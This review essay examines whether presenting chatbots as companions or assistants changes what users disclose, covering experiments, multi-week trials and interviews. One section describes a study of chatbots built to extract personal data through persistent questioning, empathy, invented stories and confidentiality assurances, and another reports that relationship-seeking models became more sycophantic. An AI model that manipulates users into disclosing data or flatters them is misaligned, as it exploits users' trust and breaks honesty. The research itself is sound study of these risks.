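A provider could still collect more text in total with the companion if people came back to it more often. Among people who started with hobbies, those who had the companion were keener to continue using the chatbot, by about a point out of 7 on both days. Across both kinds of question, people wrote about 71 words per conversation to the companion and 84 to the stranger. At those rates, a user would write more in total to the companion if they came back to it a fifth more often than they would to the stranger. But the experiment measured only whether people wanted to continue, and they were paid to come back the next day.

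### The relationship and the record

Cox and colleagues changed more than the stated relationship. The companion's second conversation appeared on the screen below the first, a visible reminder that the text still existed. The two chatbots also advertised different benefits, with one offering to know the user better and the other offering not to judge. An experimenter could separate the effects of memory and friendship by adding two more chatbots, a companion that forgets and a stranger that remembers.

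Participants' comments suggest that the chatbot's memory mattered a great deal. One who had talked to the stranger wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". Another said they were comfortable being honest because nobody was collecting and saving their thoughts. One who had talked to the companion wrote, "i think it's getting friendly but it's just harvesting some info", and others in that group kept their answers vague or left out names.

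The participant who thought nobody was saving anything was mistaken, because the researchers logged every message from both groups to fix technical faults and count words. The chatbot presented as a stranger had said only that it would not remember, but this participant took that to mean that the institution would not keep a record either. The participant therefore felt less exposed to the institution, although their actual exposure was the same as the other group's.

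Relational framing and awareness of the company are therefore hard to separate in a real product. Remembering the name of a user's sister makes a chatbot a better companion, but it also repeatedly shows the user that a record of their conversations exists. If companionship includes memory, calling a chatbot a companion can itself bring the company to mind. Even in an experiment that never mentioned the company, participants might then already hold back some of what a reminder would lead them to withhold.

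A friendly stranger is also an unusual baseline. Cox and colleagues cite the "stranger on the train" phenomenon, in which people tell a passing stranger things they might keep from friends because they don't expect to meet again. An assistant that manages someone's calendar every day isn't a passing stranger. Even if the companion drew less disclosure than the stranger, it might still draw more than an ordinary assistant.

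### Company or health advice

*Can you tell me about yourself?* (Liu, Xu and Yao, 2023) comes closer to comparing a companion with an assistant. Participants saw a screenshot of the same dialogue, in which a chatbot greeted a user and introduced itself. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot provided professional health advice, and others that it provided companionship and social support. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to give the chatbot 20 kinds of information if it needed them for a personalised service, including their age, address, weight, mental state and personal life.

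The 299 people in the analysis were more willing to disclose to the health adviser (an average of 6.49) than to the companion (5.91), a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Nobody talked to the chatbot, so it couldn't have behaved more warmly towards one group. But the description changed the chatbot's purpose along with the relationship, and a health adviser has an obvious use for someone's weight that a companion lacks. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expected more concrete rewards from the functional chatbot, and that the social one may have made them feel more social pressure and worry more about privacy.

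The average could also hide differences between the items. People might tell a companion more about their personal lives and still have a lower average because they wouldn't give it their address or weight. A provider interested in gambling debts would learn little from the average.

Liu and colleagues also varied the chatbot's name, calling it "Sam", "Assistant No.1" or "Chatbot". The name had no detectable effect on willingness in either context. It also had no detectable effect on how human the chatbot seemed, so this was a weak test of human-likeness. Of the 381 people recruited, 82 failed a question asking them to recall the name, and the researchers excluded them. A bare name, including one with "Assistant" in it, apparently has less effect than a sentence about what the chatbot is for.

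### Servants, partners and mentors

*Tools or peers?* (Zhang and Rau, 2022) gave a smart home agent the role of a servant or a mentor and a human-like or robot-like design. The mentor role and the human-like design were each associated with stronger emotional attachment, but people tended to disclose more to a human-like servant or a robot-like mentor than to a human-like mentor or a robot-like servant.

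The mentor role therefore encouraged disclosure to one agent and discouraged it to the other. If a role adds half a point for a robot-like agent and subtracts half a point for a human-like one, an experimenter who averages the two will find no effect. Perhaps people see a human-like mentor as someone whose opinion matters, and a robot-like servant as an appliance that has no use for their secrets. But this explanation was proposed after the result was known, and the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain.

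The human-like mentor also had both features associated with attachment, yet people were less inclined to disclose to it than to a human-like servant. The students in Park's study likewise disclosed more to the agent they liked less.

A partner resembles a companion more than a mentor does, because a mentor has authority over the user. Ha, Chen and colleagues compared a partner with a servant in an experiment on virtual assistants such as Siri. People had more privacy concerns with the partner than with the servant when the assistant required highly sensitive information, but felt more secure with the partner when the information was less sensitive. Similarly, in the experiment with the companion and the stranger, the companion was at a disadvantage when the topic was loneliness but not when it was hobbies. On this evidence, the woman with the gambling debt might chat more freely with a companion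 about her weekend but still hesitate to mention the debt.

*Alexa, it is creeping over me* (Mou and Meng, 2024) found that the servant role was likely to cause more privacy concern than the partner role, and in turn more resistance to voice assistants. This conflicts with the result for highly sensitive information, but not with the result for less sensitive information. The two papers may agree if Mou and Meng's participants were thinking of ordinary household requests.

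Mou and Meng also considered the company behind the assistant, which few researchers working on roles have done. Privacy concerns led to less resistance when people thought the company was socially responsible. A user's opinion of the company can therefore change how they act on a privacy concern. But resisting a product is different from withholding information while using it.

Researchers also need to know what role people assume when nobody states one. In *Servant by default?* (2023), 729 frequent users of conversational AI such as Alexa saw the relationship more as one between a master and an assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship. If chatbot users assume the same, calling a chatbot an assistant mostly confirms what they already think, and a one-line introduction may not be enough to make them see it as a companion.

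### What a label makes people believe

A label can affect disclosure by changing what people believe about the chatbot. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) measured such beliefs among 470 American adults without specialist knowledge. Participants watched either no video or one of three short videos about large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots. One video explained how the models predict the next word, another suggested everyday uses for them, and the third presented them as companions that might be able to connect with people. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

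People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They rated the models about half a point higher on both emotional and cognitive capacities, but not higher on physiological ones. The difference remained after the researchers left out the five capacities the video referred to. Even so, their average rating for emotional capacities was only 2.15, so most of them evidently did not decide that chatbots have rich emotional lives.

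The companion video did not increase people's trust in the models' output, which they rated at 4.31 after that video and 4.77 after the one about everyday uses. Trusting a program's answers is different from trusting it with a secret, but this result does not support the idea that a companion label increases every kind of trust.

Believing that a chatbot has more of a mind could encourage or discourage disclosure, because a listener that can understand might also judge. Some people in Cox and colleagues' experiment were more willing to share when they thought the chatbot could have real feelings, while others were more comfortable because it couldn't. People who believed more strongly that chatbots can be intelligent felt closer to the chatbot but wrote about seven fewer words for each additional point on the belief scale. The researchers suggest that people leave out details when they expect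 an intelligent listener to fill them in. If that is right, a label that makes a chatbot seem more intelligent could make people's answers shorter but no more guarded.

Nine months later, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect on beliefs. This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Those who had watched the companion video agreed with Theta about 77 per cent of the time, and the other groups agreed 74 to 76 per cent of the time. The differences were not significant, so the companion video changed what people believed about language models without detectably changing how much they relied on one for facts. The researchers did not test disclosure, where beliefs about a listener's mind might matter more.

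The second experiment also suggests that using a chatbot can weaken the impression left by an introduction. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated the models after working with Theta's responses rated their cognitive capacities lower than those who did the rating first. The difference was similar among people who watched the video about everyday uses. If companion apps work the same way, the label matters most at the first message, and the chatbot's behaviour matters more as the conversation goes on. But Theta answered trivia questions, and half of its responses contained inconsistencies, so a chatbot that behaved like a companion might strengthen the impression instead.

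A label can also change how much people write without making the chatbot seem friendlier. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 people talked to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Although most people suspected that Sam was also a chatbot, they wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, but they rated D12 as slightly friendlier.

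The sample is very small. Participants also met both chatbots, so they may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The introduction changed what kind of thing Sam supposedly was but said little about Sam's relationship to the user. Still, people gave shorter answers to the chatbot that seemed friendlier, which is hard to explain if ratings of friendliness are supposed to account for disclosure.

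### Controlling for perceived warmth

Researchers often use mediation analysis to try to explain why a label affects disclosure. They measure something the label might change, such as perceived warmth, and estimate how much of the label's effect on disclosure passes through it. They then adjust for perceived warmth and treat the remaining effect as the effect of the relationship itself. If the word "companion" makes the same replies seem kinder, this adjustment removes part of the label's effect on disclosure.

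A second problem can make even the remainder wrong. Suppose lonely people make up half of each group, and they rate any chatbot as warmer and tell it more than other people do. Suppose also that perceived warmth has no effect on disclosure, and that the companion label leads everyone to disclose exactly one more personal item.

| | Perceived warmth (1 to 7) | Personal items disclosed |
|---|---|---|
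| Assistant, user not lonely | 4 | 4 |
| Assistant, lonely user | 5 | 6 |
| Companion, user not lonely | 5 | 5 |
| Companion, lonely user | 6 | 7 |

Users disclosed an average of 5 items to the assistant and 6 to the companion, which correctly gives an effect of 1. Suppose a researcher then controls for perceived warmth by comparing only people who gave a rating of 5. In that comparison, the assistant's users are lonely and disclosed 6 items, while the companion's users aren't lonely and disclosed 5. The companion label now seems to reduce disclosure by one item, although it increased disclosure for every user in the example.

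A simple formula covers cases like this one, where the relationships are straight lines. Let d be the label's effect on disclosure apart from any effect through perceived warmth, and a the number of points by which the label raises perceived warmth. Let k be the number of extra items that go with each point of perceived warmth only because of loneliness. The adjusted estimate is then

d − ak,

which in the example is 1 − (1 × 2) = −1. The error disappears if the label doesn't change perceived warmth, or if no hidden trait affects both the ratings and disclosure. If lonely people rated chatbots as colder but still told them more, k would be negative and the analysis would exaggerate the label's effect.

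Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the researcher assigns only the label, and participants then rate the chatbot's warmth themselves. Grouping people by those ratings undoes the balance that random assignment created.

Researchers can also measure loneliness beforehand and adjust for it. Cox and colleagues took a similar precaution by asking people before the conversation how readily they tell others about distressing experiences. This helps only with the traits researchers thought to measure, not with a bad day at work or a fondness for typing that makes some people both enjoy chatbots and write more to them.

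The timing of the ratings is another problem. Participants normally rate the chatbot after talking to it, so disclosure may affect how warm they think it is. For example, someone who has confided a debt and received a kind answer may rate the chatbot as warmer for that reason. Asking for the rating before the first message would avoid this, but participants would then be judging only the introduction.

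Mediation analysis can still help identify explanations worth testing. In Zhang and Rau's experiment, for example, social presence statistically linked the human-like design to emotional attachment. Random assignment supports the conclusion that the design changed social presence, but concluding that social presence then caused attachment also requires assuming that no unmeasured trait affected both.

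### Varying the label and the manner separately

No published experiment appears to have measured disclosure under all four combinations of a companion or assistant label with a warm or cool manner. Kim and Wang (2025) came close in an *International Journal of Advertising* study of mental health chatbots. They varied how much emotional support the chatbot gave and whether its profile was human-like or machine-like. More support reduced psychological reactance, the urge to resist perceived pressure, especially when the profile was human-like. People with less reactance disclosed more, but this link is an association, so the caution about mediation applies here too.

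The result suggests that presentation and behaviour may reinforce each other. But a human-like profile makes a chatbot resemble a person without establishing whether it is a friend. Chen, Li and Ham's experiment varied a chatbot's picture and wording independently. It has the same limitation, and it measured only how inclined people were to disclose.

The best design to copy comes from a study of friendship. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German university students answered increasingly personal questions online and read a partner's answers to the same questions. A language model had written some of the partners' answers in advance, and human volunteers had written the others. In one of the two experiments, which covered 334 students, the researchers told students that their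 partner was a human or an AI, regardless of who had written the answers. They could therefore estimate the effect of the label separately from the effect of the text.

Students who believed their partner was an AI felt less close to it and wrote shorter answers, whether a person or an AI had written its text. They still felt closer by the end than they had at the start. In the other experiment, all the students believed they were talking to a person. When the questions were personal, those who read the AI's answers used slightly more words about themselves, emotions and social life than those who read the volunteers' answers, but wrote about the same amount. They may have been reciprocating, since the AI's answers also contained more such words. Students who felt closer to their partner did not reliably use more of these words.

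An experimenter could replace the human and AI labels with "companion" and "assistant", and write a warm and a cool version of the partner's answers. The chatbot's warmth and amount of self-disclosure would then be the same under both labels, though the conversation would lack realism, as scripted conversations usually do.

The two descriptions would also have to match in everything except the relationship, including what the chatbot remembers, what it is for and which company runs it. An assistant's behaviour can imply a relationship that its label doesn't mention. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) altered a language model to seek a relationship with users more or less strongly. Relationship-seeking made people more comfortable sharing personal information, although their comfort was high in every condition. If the assistant's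 replies also sought a relationship with the user, the experiment would be comparing two companions, even though one was labelled an assistant.

Such an experiment would need even more participants than a comparison of two labels. Detecting whether the label has a larger effect for warm chatbots than for cool ones would take nearly 800 participants in each of the four groups, if the two label effects differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. Adding a reminder about the company to half the conversations would double the number of groups to eight.

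The existing experiments limit how large an effect a companion label could plausibly have. In Cox and colleagues' data, the companion drew at most about three more words than the stranger on emotional questions. If the relationship itself had added 20 words, the promise to remember and the other differences would have had to take away at least 17. That could have happened, given how participants talked about memory, but nobody has measured it. A rough calculation from Liu and colleagues' figures suggests that describing the chatbot as a companion lowered people's willingness to disclose by between 0.1 and 1 point out of 10. If the companion relationship by itself had added a full point, the missing medical purpose would have had to lower willingness by more than a point.

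The word "companion" therefore seems unlikely to cause a large, automatic increase in disclosure, at least when people first meet a chatbot. It may still have a modest effect in either direction, or one that grows over weeks of use. The participants in both experiments were also there for research and had not sought out a companion, unlike people who download a companion app because they are lonely.

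## Trials of complete chatbot personas

Some trials test whole personas, which may ask personal questions, sympathise with the answers, tell stories and refer to earlier conversations. These trials are closer to real products than experiments that test a single line of text, but they make it harder to tell which feature caused any difference in disclosure.

### Four ways of asking

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built twelve chatbots by giving each of three language models four different sets of instructions. The models were a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and a small model from Mistral. The analysis covered 502 people recruited through Prolific, each randomly assigned one chatbot to talk to about anything they liked. At first, the researchers told them only that the study was about their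 experience of using a chatbot.

The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions to chat with the user. The direct chatbot asked for personal information in every exchange. The user-benefit chatbot did what the user wanted before asking for personal information. The reciprocal chatbot also helped the user and asked for information, but it was also told to show empathy, share short stories about other people's similar experiences, validate the user's feelings, be non-judgemental and assure the user of confidentiality.

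A separate program then searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from names and hobbies to credit card numbers, and counted what it found. Its results agreed well with a human coder's on a sample of 60 conversations. The count measures how much personal information users disclosed, not how intimate it was.

| Chatbot | Personal items disclosed | People caught giving false data |
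|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest, mostly close to zero | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign | 4 |
| User-benefit | More than reciprocal | 17 |
| Direct | About the same as user-benefit | 16 |

Every difference in the number of items was significant except the one between the direct and user-benefit chatbots. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health conditions.

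Zhan and colleagues expected the user-benefit chatbot to collect the most, on the theory that people trade privacy for something useful. It may have failed to collect more than the direct chatbot because the two behaved alike. In 54 per cent of cases, the direct chatbot helped the user before asking for anything, without being instructed to.

### Fewer items, but more honest ones

People often found the direct and user-benefit chatbots intrusive. They expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit one. One person who wanted advice on changing jobs had expected questions about skills and was annoyed to be asked for a name and age. Others gave vague or made-up answers, sometimes openly, like the user who gave the name "Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)".

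The reciprocal chatbot asked for personal information about as often, yet people judged it the least risky of the three that sought data. They trusted it about as much as the benign one and found its questions about as relevant and justified. With roughly 125 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference in trust of a quarter of a standard deviation, so it doesn't show that people trusted the two equally.

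The table's figures for false data come from a check on what people said about themselves afterwards. Zhan and colleagues took 70 people who reported giving false data and compared their conversations with Prolific's records. They could check 41 of them and confirmed false data for 40. They could also check 20 of another 70 people who said they had told the truth, and confirmed that 17 had. The benign chatbot's low figure partly reflects how little people told it, since people who don't mention their age can't give a false one. This explanation fits the reciprocal chatbot less well, because it asked many questions.

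The paper's summary describes the social strategies as the most effective, and a King's College London press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), says the same of the reciprocal chatbots. The reciprocal chatbot collected fewer items than either of the other data-seeking designs, so the claim is wrong by that measure. It holds in the sense that the reciprocal chatbot collected more than the benign one while arousing little suspicion and receiving few lies. Later in the paper, Zhan and colleagues more accurately describe the reciprocal data as less plentiful but more truthful.

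A company might well prefer such data. A false age is worse than a missing one for most purposes, and a customer who feels interrogated may not come back. But it is unclear whether the reciprocal chatbot collected more true items in total. If a chatbot collects N items and a share f of them is false, it has N(1 − f) true ones. The reciprocal chatbot (R) therefore beats the direct one (D) only if

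N<sub>R</sub> / N<sub>D</sub> > (1 − f<sub>D</sub>) / (1 − f<sub>R</sub>).

If 30 per cent of the items people gave the direct chatbot were false, and 10 per cent of those they gave the reciprocal one, the reciprocal chatbot would need more than 78 per cent as many items to collect more true ones. Zhan and colleagues checked how many people gave false data, which doesn't establish what share of the items was false.

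King's College London also says that data-seeking chatbots can get people to reveal up to 12.5 times more information. That ratio does not appear in the paper's text, and any such ratio would be unstable because the benign chatbot's count was close to zero.

### Questions, sympathy and a promise

Much of the gap between the reciprocal and benign chatbots may come from persistent questioning rather than a friendly persona. In about 85 per cent of its conversations, the benign chatbot rarely asked for personal information, and most people don't mention their nationality unprompted. The results for the three language models fit this explanation. The Mistral chatbots often stopped asking after two or three exchanges, and they collected the least. The large Llama model sometimes asked several questions at once and collected the most. A provider could build the same persistence into an assistant.

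The user-benefit chatbot is a better baseline for warmth, because it also helped people and asked for information at a similar rate. Compared with that baseline, the reciprocal additions reduced the number of items people disclosed and made people more honest. If warmth simply made people say more, they would have disclosed more items.

The counting method may explain some of this. The reciprocal chatbots tended to ask about the problem the user had raised, which prompts a longer story than a question like "What is your name and your age?" One person who wanted honeymoon advice from a reciprocal chatbot explained that the couple had met at 16 and that their mother still opposed the match. A program that counts categories might count no more in that answer than in one that gives a name, an age and a city.

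The assurance of confidentiality is the only one of the reciprocal chatbot's instructions that concerns what happens to the information. Someone told that a conversation is confidential has a reason to rate the risk as low even if the chatbot is curt. The reciprocal instructions may therefore have both made the chatbot warmer and eased worries about the institution. The institution's actual access was the same in every group, since the researchers logged all the conversations and one of them coded every dialogue. Adding the same assurance to the direct chatbot, or removing it from the reciprocal one, would help to separate the two effects.

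None of the four sets of instructions called the chatbot a companion, but one person said that using the reciprocal version felt "like I'm chatting with a friend on a messaging app". The chatbot's manner seems to have suggested a relationship that nobody had stated, as it did for the Japanese students who compared a chatty program to a counsellor. But a few people found the stories about others inauthentic, and one told the chatbot "You're just an AI" and asked why it wanted to know.

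### A form with a way out

Zhan and colleagues also showed 50 other people a web form before a promised conversation with a chatbot. The form invited them to share details such as their age, income and religion in return for a more personalised chat. They could click "Provide Data" or "Continue Without". Only 12 of the 50, or 24 per cent, provided anything. Three completed every field, and all three gave false information.

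More than 90 per cent of people who used the data-seeking chatbots disclosed something. With the large Llama model, 39 out of 40 people did so under the user-benefit instructions and 40 out of 43 under the reciprocal ones.

This comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage. People could skip the entire form with one click, whereas chatbot users had to ignore or refuse each question in the middle of a conversation. Forms can also do far better than 24 per cent. In the British questionnaire about drugs, illness and sexual partners, people who had signed up to complete it answered more than nine in ten questions. Zhan and colleagues also compare the share of requests that chatbot users answered (84 and 88 per cent) with the share of people who completed the whole form (6 per cent). These are different measures, and the second counts someone who filled in half the form as a failure.

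The difference in richness is more convincing. The form ended with a request for any other personal information that might help, which drew three replies on the level of "I like country music". With the chatbots, 92.5 per cent of people in the user-benefit group and 90.7 per cent in the reciprocal group went beyond the form's fixed fields, giving details about their families, living arrangements or health. Since these rates were similar, the back-and-forth of a conversation probably mattered more here than sympathy did.

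### Would they tell ChatGPT?

The chatbots ran on a university's computers. To see how far the results might apply to commercial products, Zhan and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they would share the same information with a chatbot such as ChatGPT. They report that participants were comparably willing to do so, including those who had used the data-seeking versions.

The answers suggest that people did not regard the university as an unusually safe recipient, but they are weak evidence about awareness of a company. "The same information" meant something different in each group. For many users of the benign chatbot it was almost nothing, and for Josh it included a made-up name. People had also just disclosed the information and might have felt inconsistent calling it too private for a product that nearly all of them had used. Most importantly, the question came after the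 conversation, so it could not have affected what they typed.

The false answers may be more revealing. Some participants lied to the chatbot about their age, gender or country, although they had entered their Prolific ID before the chat began and the researchers could use it to look up these facts. Perhaps they treated the chatbot as separate from the researchers, or perhaps they didn't realise that the researchers could do this. In either case, they don't seem to have been reasoning about who held their data.

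### Trials lasting days or weeks

Zhan and colleagues' participants had only one session, but four other trials lasted from five days to four weeks. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave people a relationship-advice chatbot that either had or lacked information about them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied ChatGPT in text and voice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* used models with stronger or weaker relationship-seeking behavior. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested the companion app Replika. Three of the four trials measured disclosure, in very different ways, and one did not measure it.

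| Trial | Length | What differed between groups | Measure of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice chatbot | 5 days | Memory, a survey profile, or neither | Users' ratings and a count of disclosures in their messages |
| ChatGPT | 28 days | Text or voice, and the topic | A language model's scores for the conversations |
| Steered models | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking, memory and topic | Weekly rating of comfort with sharing personal thoughts |
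| Replika | 21 days | Replika or word games | None among the main scales |

### Memory

Akbulut and colleagues analysed data from 992 people who each had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes with a chatbot. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. Another group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand. The third group's chatbot started afresh each day.

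The number of disclosures in people's messages rose over the five days in every group, and it rose faster with memory. The estimated increase from the first day to the last was about 0.6 without any personalisation and about 1.0 with memory. The average count over all five days was 3.04 without personalisation and 3.34 with memory, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.052). The faster rise was significant (p = 0.011), but the analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not correct for the number of outcomes they examined, so the effect of memory is probably small and may not be real.

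People didn't report disclosing more to the chatbot with memory. The groups rated their conversations as equally intimate and gave similar answers to a final questionnaire about sharing things like guilt and their deepest feelings. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have shared more without perceiving the conversation as more intimate. Alternatively, the additional disclosures may have been trivial, which would raise a count of disclosures without raising ratings of intimacy.

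If the effect is real, perceived warmth is unlikely to explain it, because the groups rated the chatbot as equally friendly, kind and pleasant and felt equally close to it. Memory wasn't the only difference, since the printed instructions for both personalised versions also told the model to match the user's tone and emotional intensity. But the increase was less consistent for the chatbot with the survey profile, which had the same instruction.

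Memory could increase disclosure without making users feel closer to the chatbot. If a user has mentioned an argument with a sister, the chatbot can later ask how it ended, and the answer is a new disclosure. Memory also spares users from repeating themselves, which should lower a simple count of disclosures, so the count may understate how much new information memory brings out.

In the companion-or-stranger experiment, by contrast, people felt less comfortable answering emotional questions when the chatbot had promised at the start to remember. Akbulut and colleagues instructed their chatbot not to say that it had a summary, although people noticed the personalisation. A provider might therefore get more disclosure by using its records without mentioning them than by describing them as a feature of the friendship.

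The steering trial also compared models with and without memory. People could easily tell them apart, rating models with memory at 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations and models without it at 33. Yet memory had mostly null effects on the trial's outcomes. Among models without memory, people rated the relationship-seeking ones about 13 points higher than the others for seeming to remember. Users can evidently mistake a friendly manner for a good memory, so experimenters can't control how much people think a chatbot remembers just by controlling its actual memory.

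### Time and closeness

According to social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed in 1973, human relationships deepen as people disclose more intimate things across a wider range of topics. If the same process happens with chatbots, disclosure and closeness should rise together over time.

In the advice trial, people in every group reported more closeness and more intimate conversations with each session. But the conversations had assigned topics, which became more demanding down the list. The first was the foundations of a healthy relationship, the fourth was a time when someone had hurt the participant, and the last was a difficult conversation the participant needed to have, which meant describing the people and the quarrel. If people took the topics in the listed order, the topics alone could explain the daily increase. Without a random order, or a group that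 discussed the same topic every day, the trial can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of the topics.

The steering trial began with 2,028 British adults. It assigned half of them to talk about their emotional and personal lives for four weeks and the other half to debate government policy. Each week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they had felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts with the AI. People who discussed their own lives averaged 6.7 points higher. The gap grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth, so people may become more comfortable talking about personal things with practice. But the gap would also have widened if the policy group had become less comfortable.

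Growing closeness is a poor explanation for the widening gap, because people's sense of being understood by the AI and connected to it fell by 1.7 points a week during the trial. If comfort with disclosure depended mainly on that feeling, it should have been hard to sustain. Habit may be enough to explain the gap, much as people keep telling their hairdresser about their lives without growing closer.

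Relationship-seeking had a much larger effect on how people saw the AI than on their comfort with disclosure. People rated the models that sought a relationship 14.5 points higher than those that avoided one on a scale from "tool" to "friend", and 10.3 points higher on perceived understanding. Comfort with sharing personal thoughts rose by only 2.5 points. Even if seeing the AI as a friend caused that entire increase, a large change in the perceived relationship would have made people only slightly more comfortable. Average comfort was 68 out of 100, so there was some room for a larger increase.

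The rating measures how people felt about disclosing, and they might have disclosed more without feeling more comfortable. In the advice trial, the disclosure count and the ratings did show different results. The steering result is still evidence against the idea that people will feel dramatically safer confiding in an AI that seems like a friend.

### How much warmth could explain

The steered models differed in much more than the relationship they implied. The researchers trained the steering to produce humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, interest in the user and gradual self-disclosure by the model. To check that it worked, they used a single score that combined ratings of how warm, sociable and sensitive the model seemed with ratings of whether it was more like a tool or a friend. The steering also made the model more likely to agree with users. In technical tests,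 which used slightly more extreme settings than the main trial, the sycophancy score was 37 per cent at the most relationship-avoiding setting and 89 per cent at the most relationship-seeking one.

Any of these changes alone could account for the 2.5 points, whether through warmth, reciprocity or the pleasure of being agreed with. The result can be explained without an added effect of relational framing.

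The technique could still be useful for measuring such an effect. A chatbot's manner tends to change in live conversations depending on what the user says. The researchers simulated users who asked the model to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Models given only written style instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. An experimenter could steer two chatbots to the same strength and call one a companion and the other an assistant, with less risk that the conversations would make them behave differently.

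Ordinary assistants would make an awkward "cold" baseline for such an experiment because many are already fairly warm. On the trial's scale from −1 to +1, the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3. People's attachment peaked at 0.5 and was lower at +1, so a companion much warmer than today's assistants might lose some of its appeal.

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI analysed 981 people in a 28-day trial of ChatGPT. Some used the normal text version, while others used a voice version instructed to be either professional or emotionally engaging. A language model scored how much information, thought and feeling people disclosed.

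People disclosed more information and thoughts to the engaging voice than to the professional one, but expressed about as much feeling to both. The label and company were the same for both voices, so the comparison roughly isolates the effect of warmth. However, people also talked longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day, against 5.6), which may explain some of the extra disclosure.

Text drew the most disclosure, although people spent only 4.4 minutes a day on it. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private than speaking, especially in public. That concern is horizontal (about privacy from other people), since OpenAI receives the words either way.

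Warmth could also explain the result for text, because the three versions rank in the same order for empathy as for disclosure. About 47 per cent of the text chatbot's messages were empathetic, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the professional one. But the causation may run the other way, since people who typed brought up more problems, which gave the chatbot more occasion to sympathise. These comparisons were exploratory, and the disclosure scores pool conversations from all four weeks, so they don't show whether people disclosed more over time.

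### Who chooses the subject

Researchers set the topic in most of these longer conversations. The advice chatbot introduced a topic each day, and users of the steered models picked one from a menu. Fang and colleagues gave a third of their participants daily personal prompts, which they likened to using a companion, and another third impersonal prompts, which they likened to using an assistant. Someone told to reflect on what she is grateful for will say something personal regardless of what the chatbot is called.

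A trial that assigns everyone the same subject leaves out what may be the most important way a companion label could affect disclosure, which is by changing what people talk about. The woman with the gambling debt has to decide whether to bring it up at all. If "companion" makes that subject seem appropriate and "assistant" makes it seem out of place, the label could have a large effect on what she discloses. The steering results make this possibility worth taking seriously, since the topic affected people's comfort more than twice as much as the model's manner did (6.7 points against 2.5).

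A trial could test this by letting people choose the subject and recording what they raise in their first few messages. One group in the ChatGPT trial could talk about anything, but everyone in it used the same product under the same name.

### Three weeks with Replika

Only one of the four longer trials, by Guingrich and Graziano, used a product sold as a companion. They randomly assigned 183 Americans to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, and 155 finished. The main outcomes were loneliness, social health and the effect on other relationships. For security, the researchers asked the Replika users not to disclose sensitive or identifying information, so even a full count of their disclosures would have underestimated disclosure in ordinary use. Word games are also a poor stand-in for an assistant because users can't confide in them.

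In the trial, people who began the study wanting someone to talk to, or wanting company or support, attributed more human qualities to Replika over the following weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness at the start had almost no such association (0.03). The wish for company may therefore help predict who responds to a companion, and researchers testing whether a companion label works better on some people should measure it as well as loneliness.

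Guingrich and Graziano waited until the final interview to ask participants for permission to collect their conversations. They reasoned that people might use Replika differently if they knew someone would view their chats. They could have tested this by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants at the start that their chats would be viewed. Doing the same with a second group who used an assistant would have shown whether the warning affected use of the companion more than use of the assistant. But the warning would have been about researchers reading the chats, not the company that runs Replika.

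## Interviews, surveys and chat logs from chatbot users

Interviews, surveys and chat logs give a fuller picture than trials of what people tell companion chatbots. Trial participants talk to a chatbot the researchers give them, often on a subject the researchers chose, while everyday users choose both, and some have confided in the same chatbot for months. These sources are much less useful for explaining why people disclose what they do, because researchers did not assign the users to a companion or an assistant.

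### Trusting the companion but not the company

Chiu and Foote interviewed eight men and seven women, aged 18 to 44, in February and March 2025. They recruited participants through a research panel and a Reddit forum for users of Replika, which was the main companion app for ten of the fifteen. They grouped the answers into themes, mostly without counting how many people held each view. Disclosure in this study means what people remembered telling a companion and were willing to repeat to a researcher.

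Participants remembered telling their companion chatbots a lot, including details about their health, finances, relationships and sex lives. Many were more open with their companions than with ChatGPT. One participant withheld their deepest secrets and described what they did share as "medium range". Another said that a companion's friendly manner made it easy to overshare by mistake. Several felt safer with a companion than with a friend because the companion had no connection to anyone else in their lives and could not gossip.

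Participants were more careful with details that could identify them. Chiu and Foote cite two participants who withheld their full names, four who withheld photos and two who withheld government identifiers such as Social Security numbers. Four gave the companion a fake name, and one signed up with a separate email address. Ten of the fifteen took at least one of these precautions. One participant reasoned that nobody could really trace text to its writer, but that a face on the company's servers would be easy to trace. However, one of the four who used a fake name was comfortable sharing photos.

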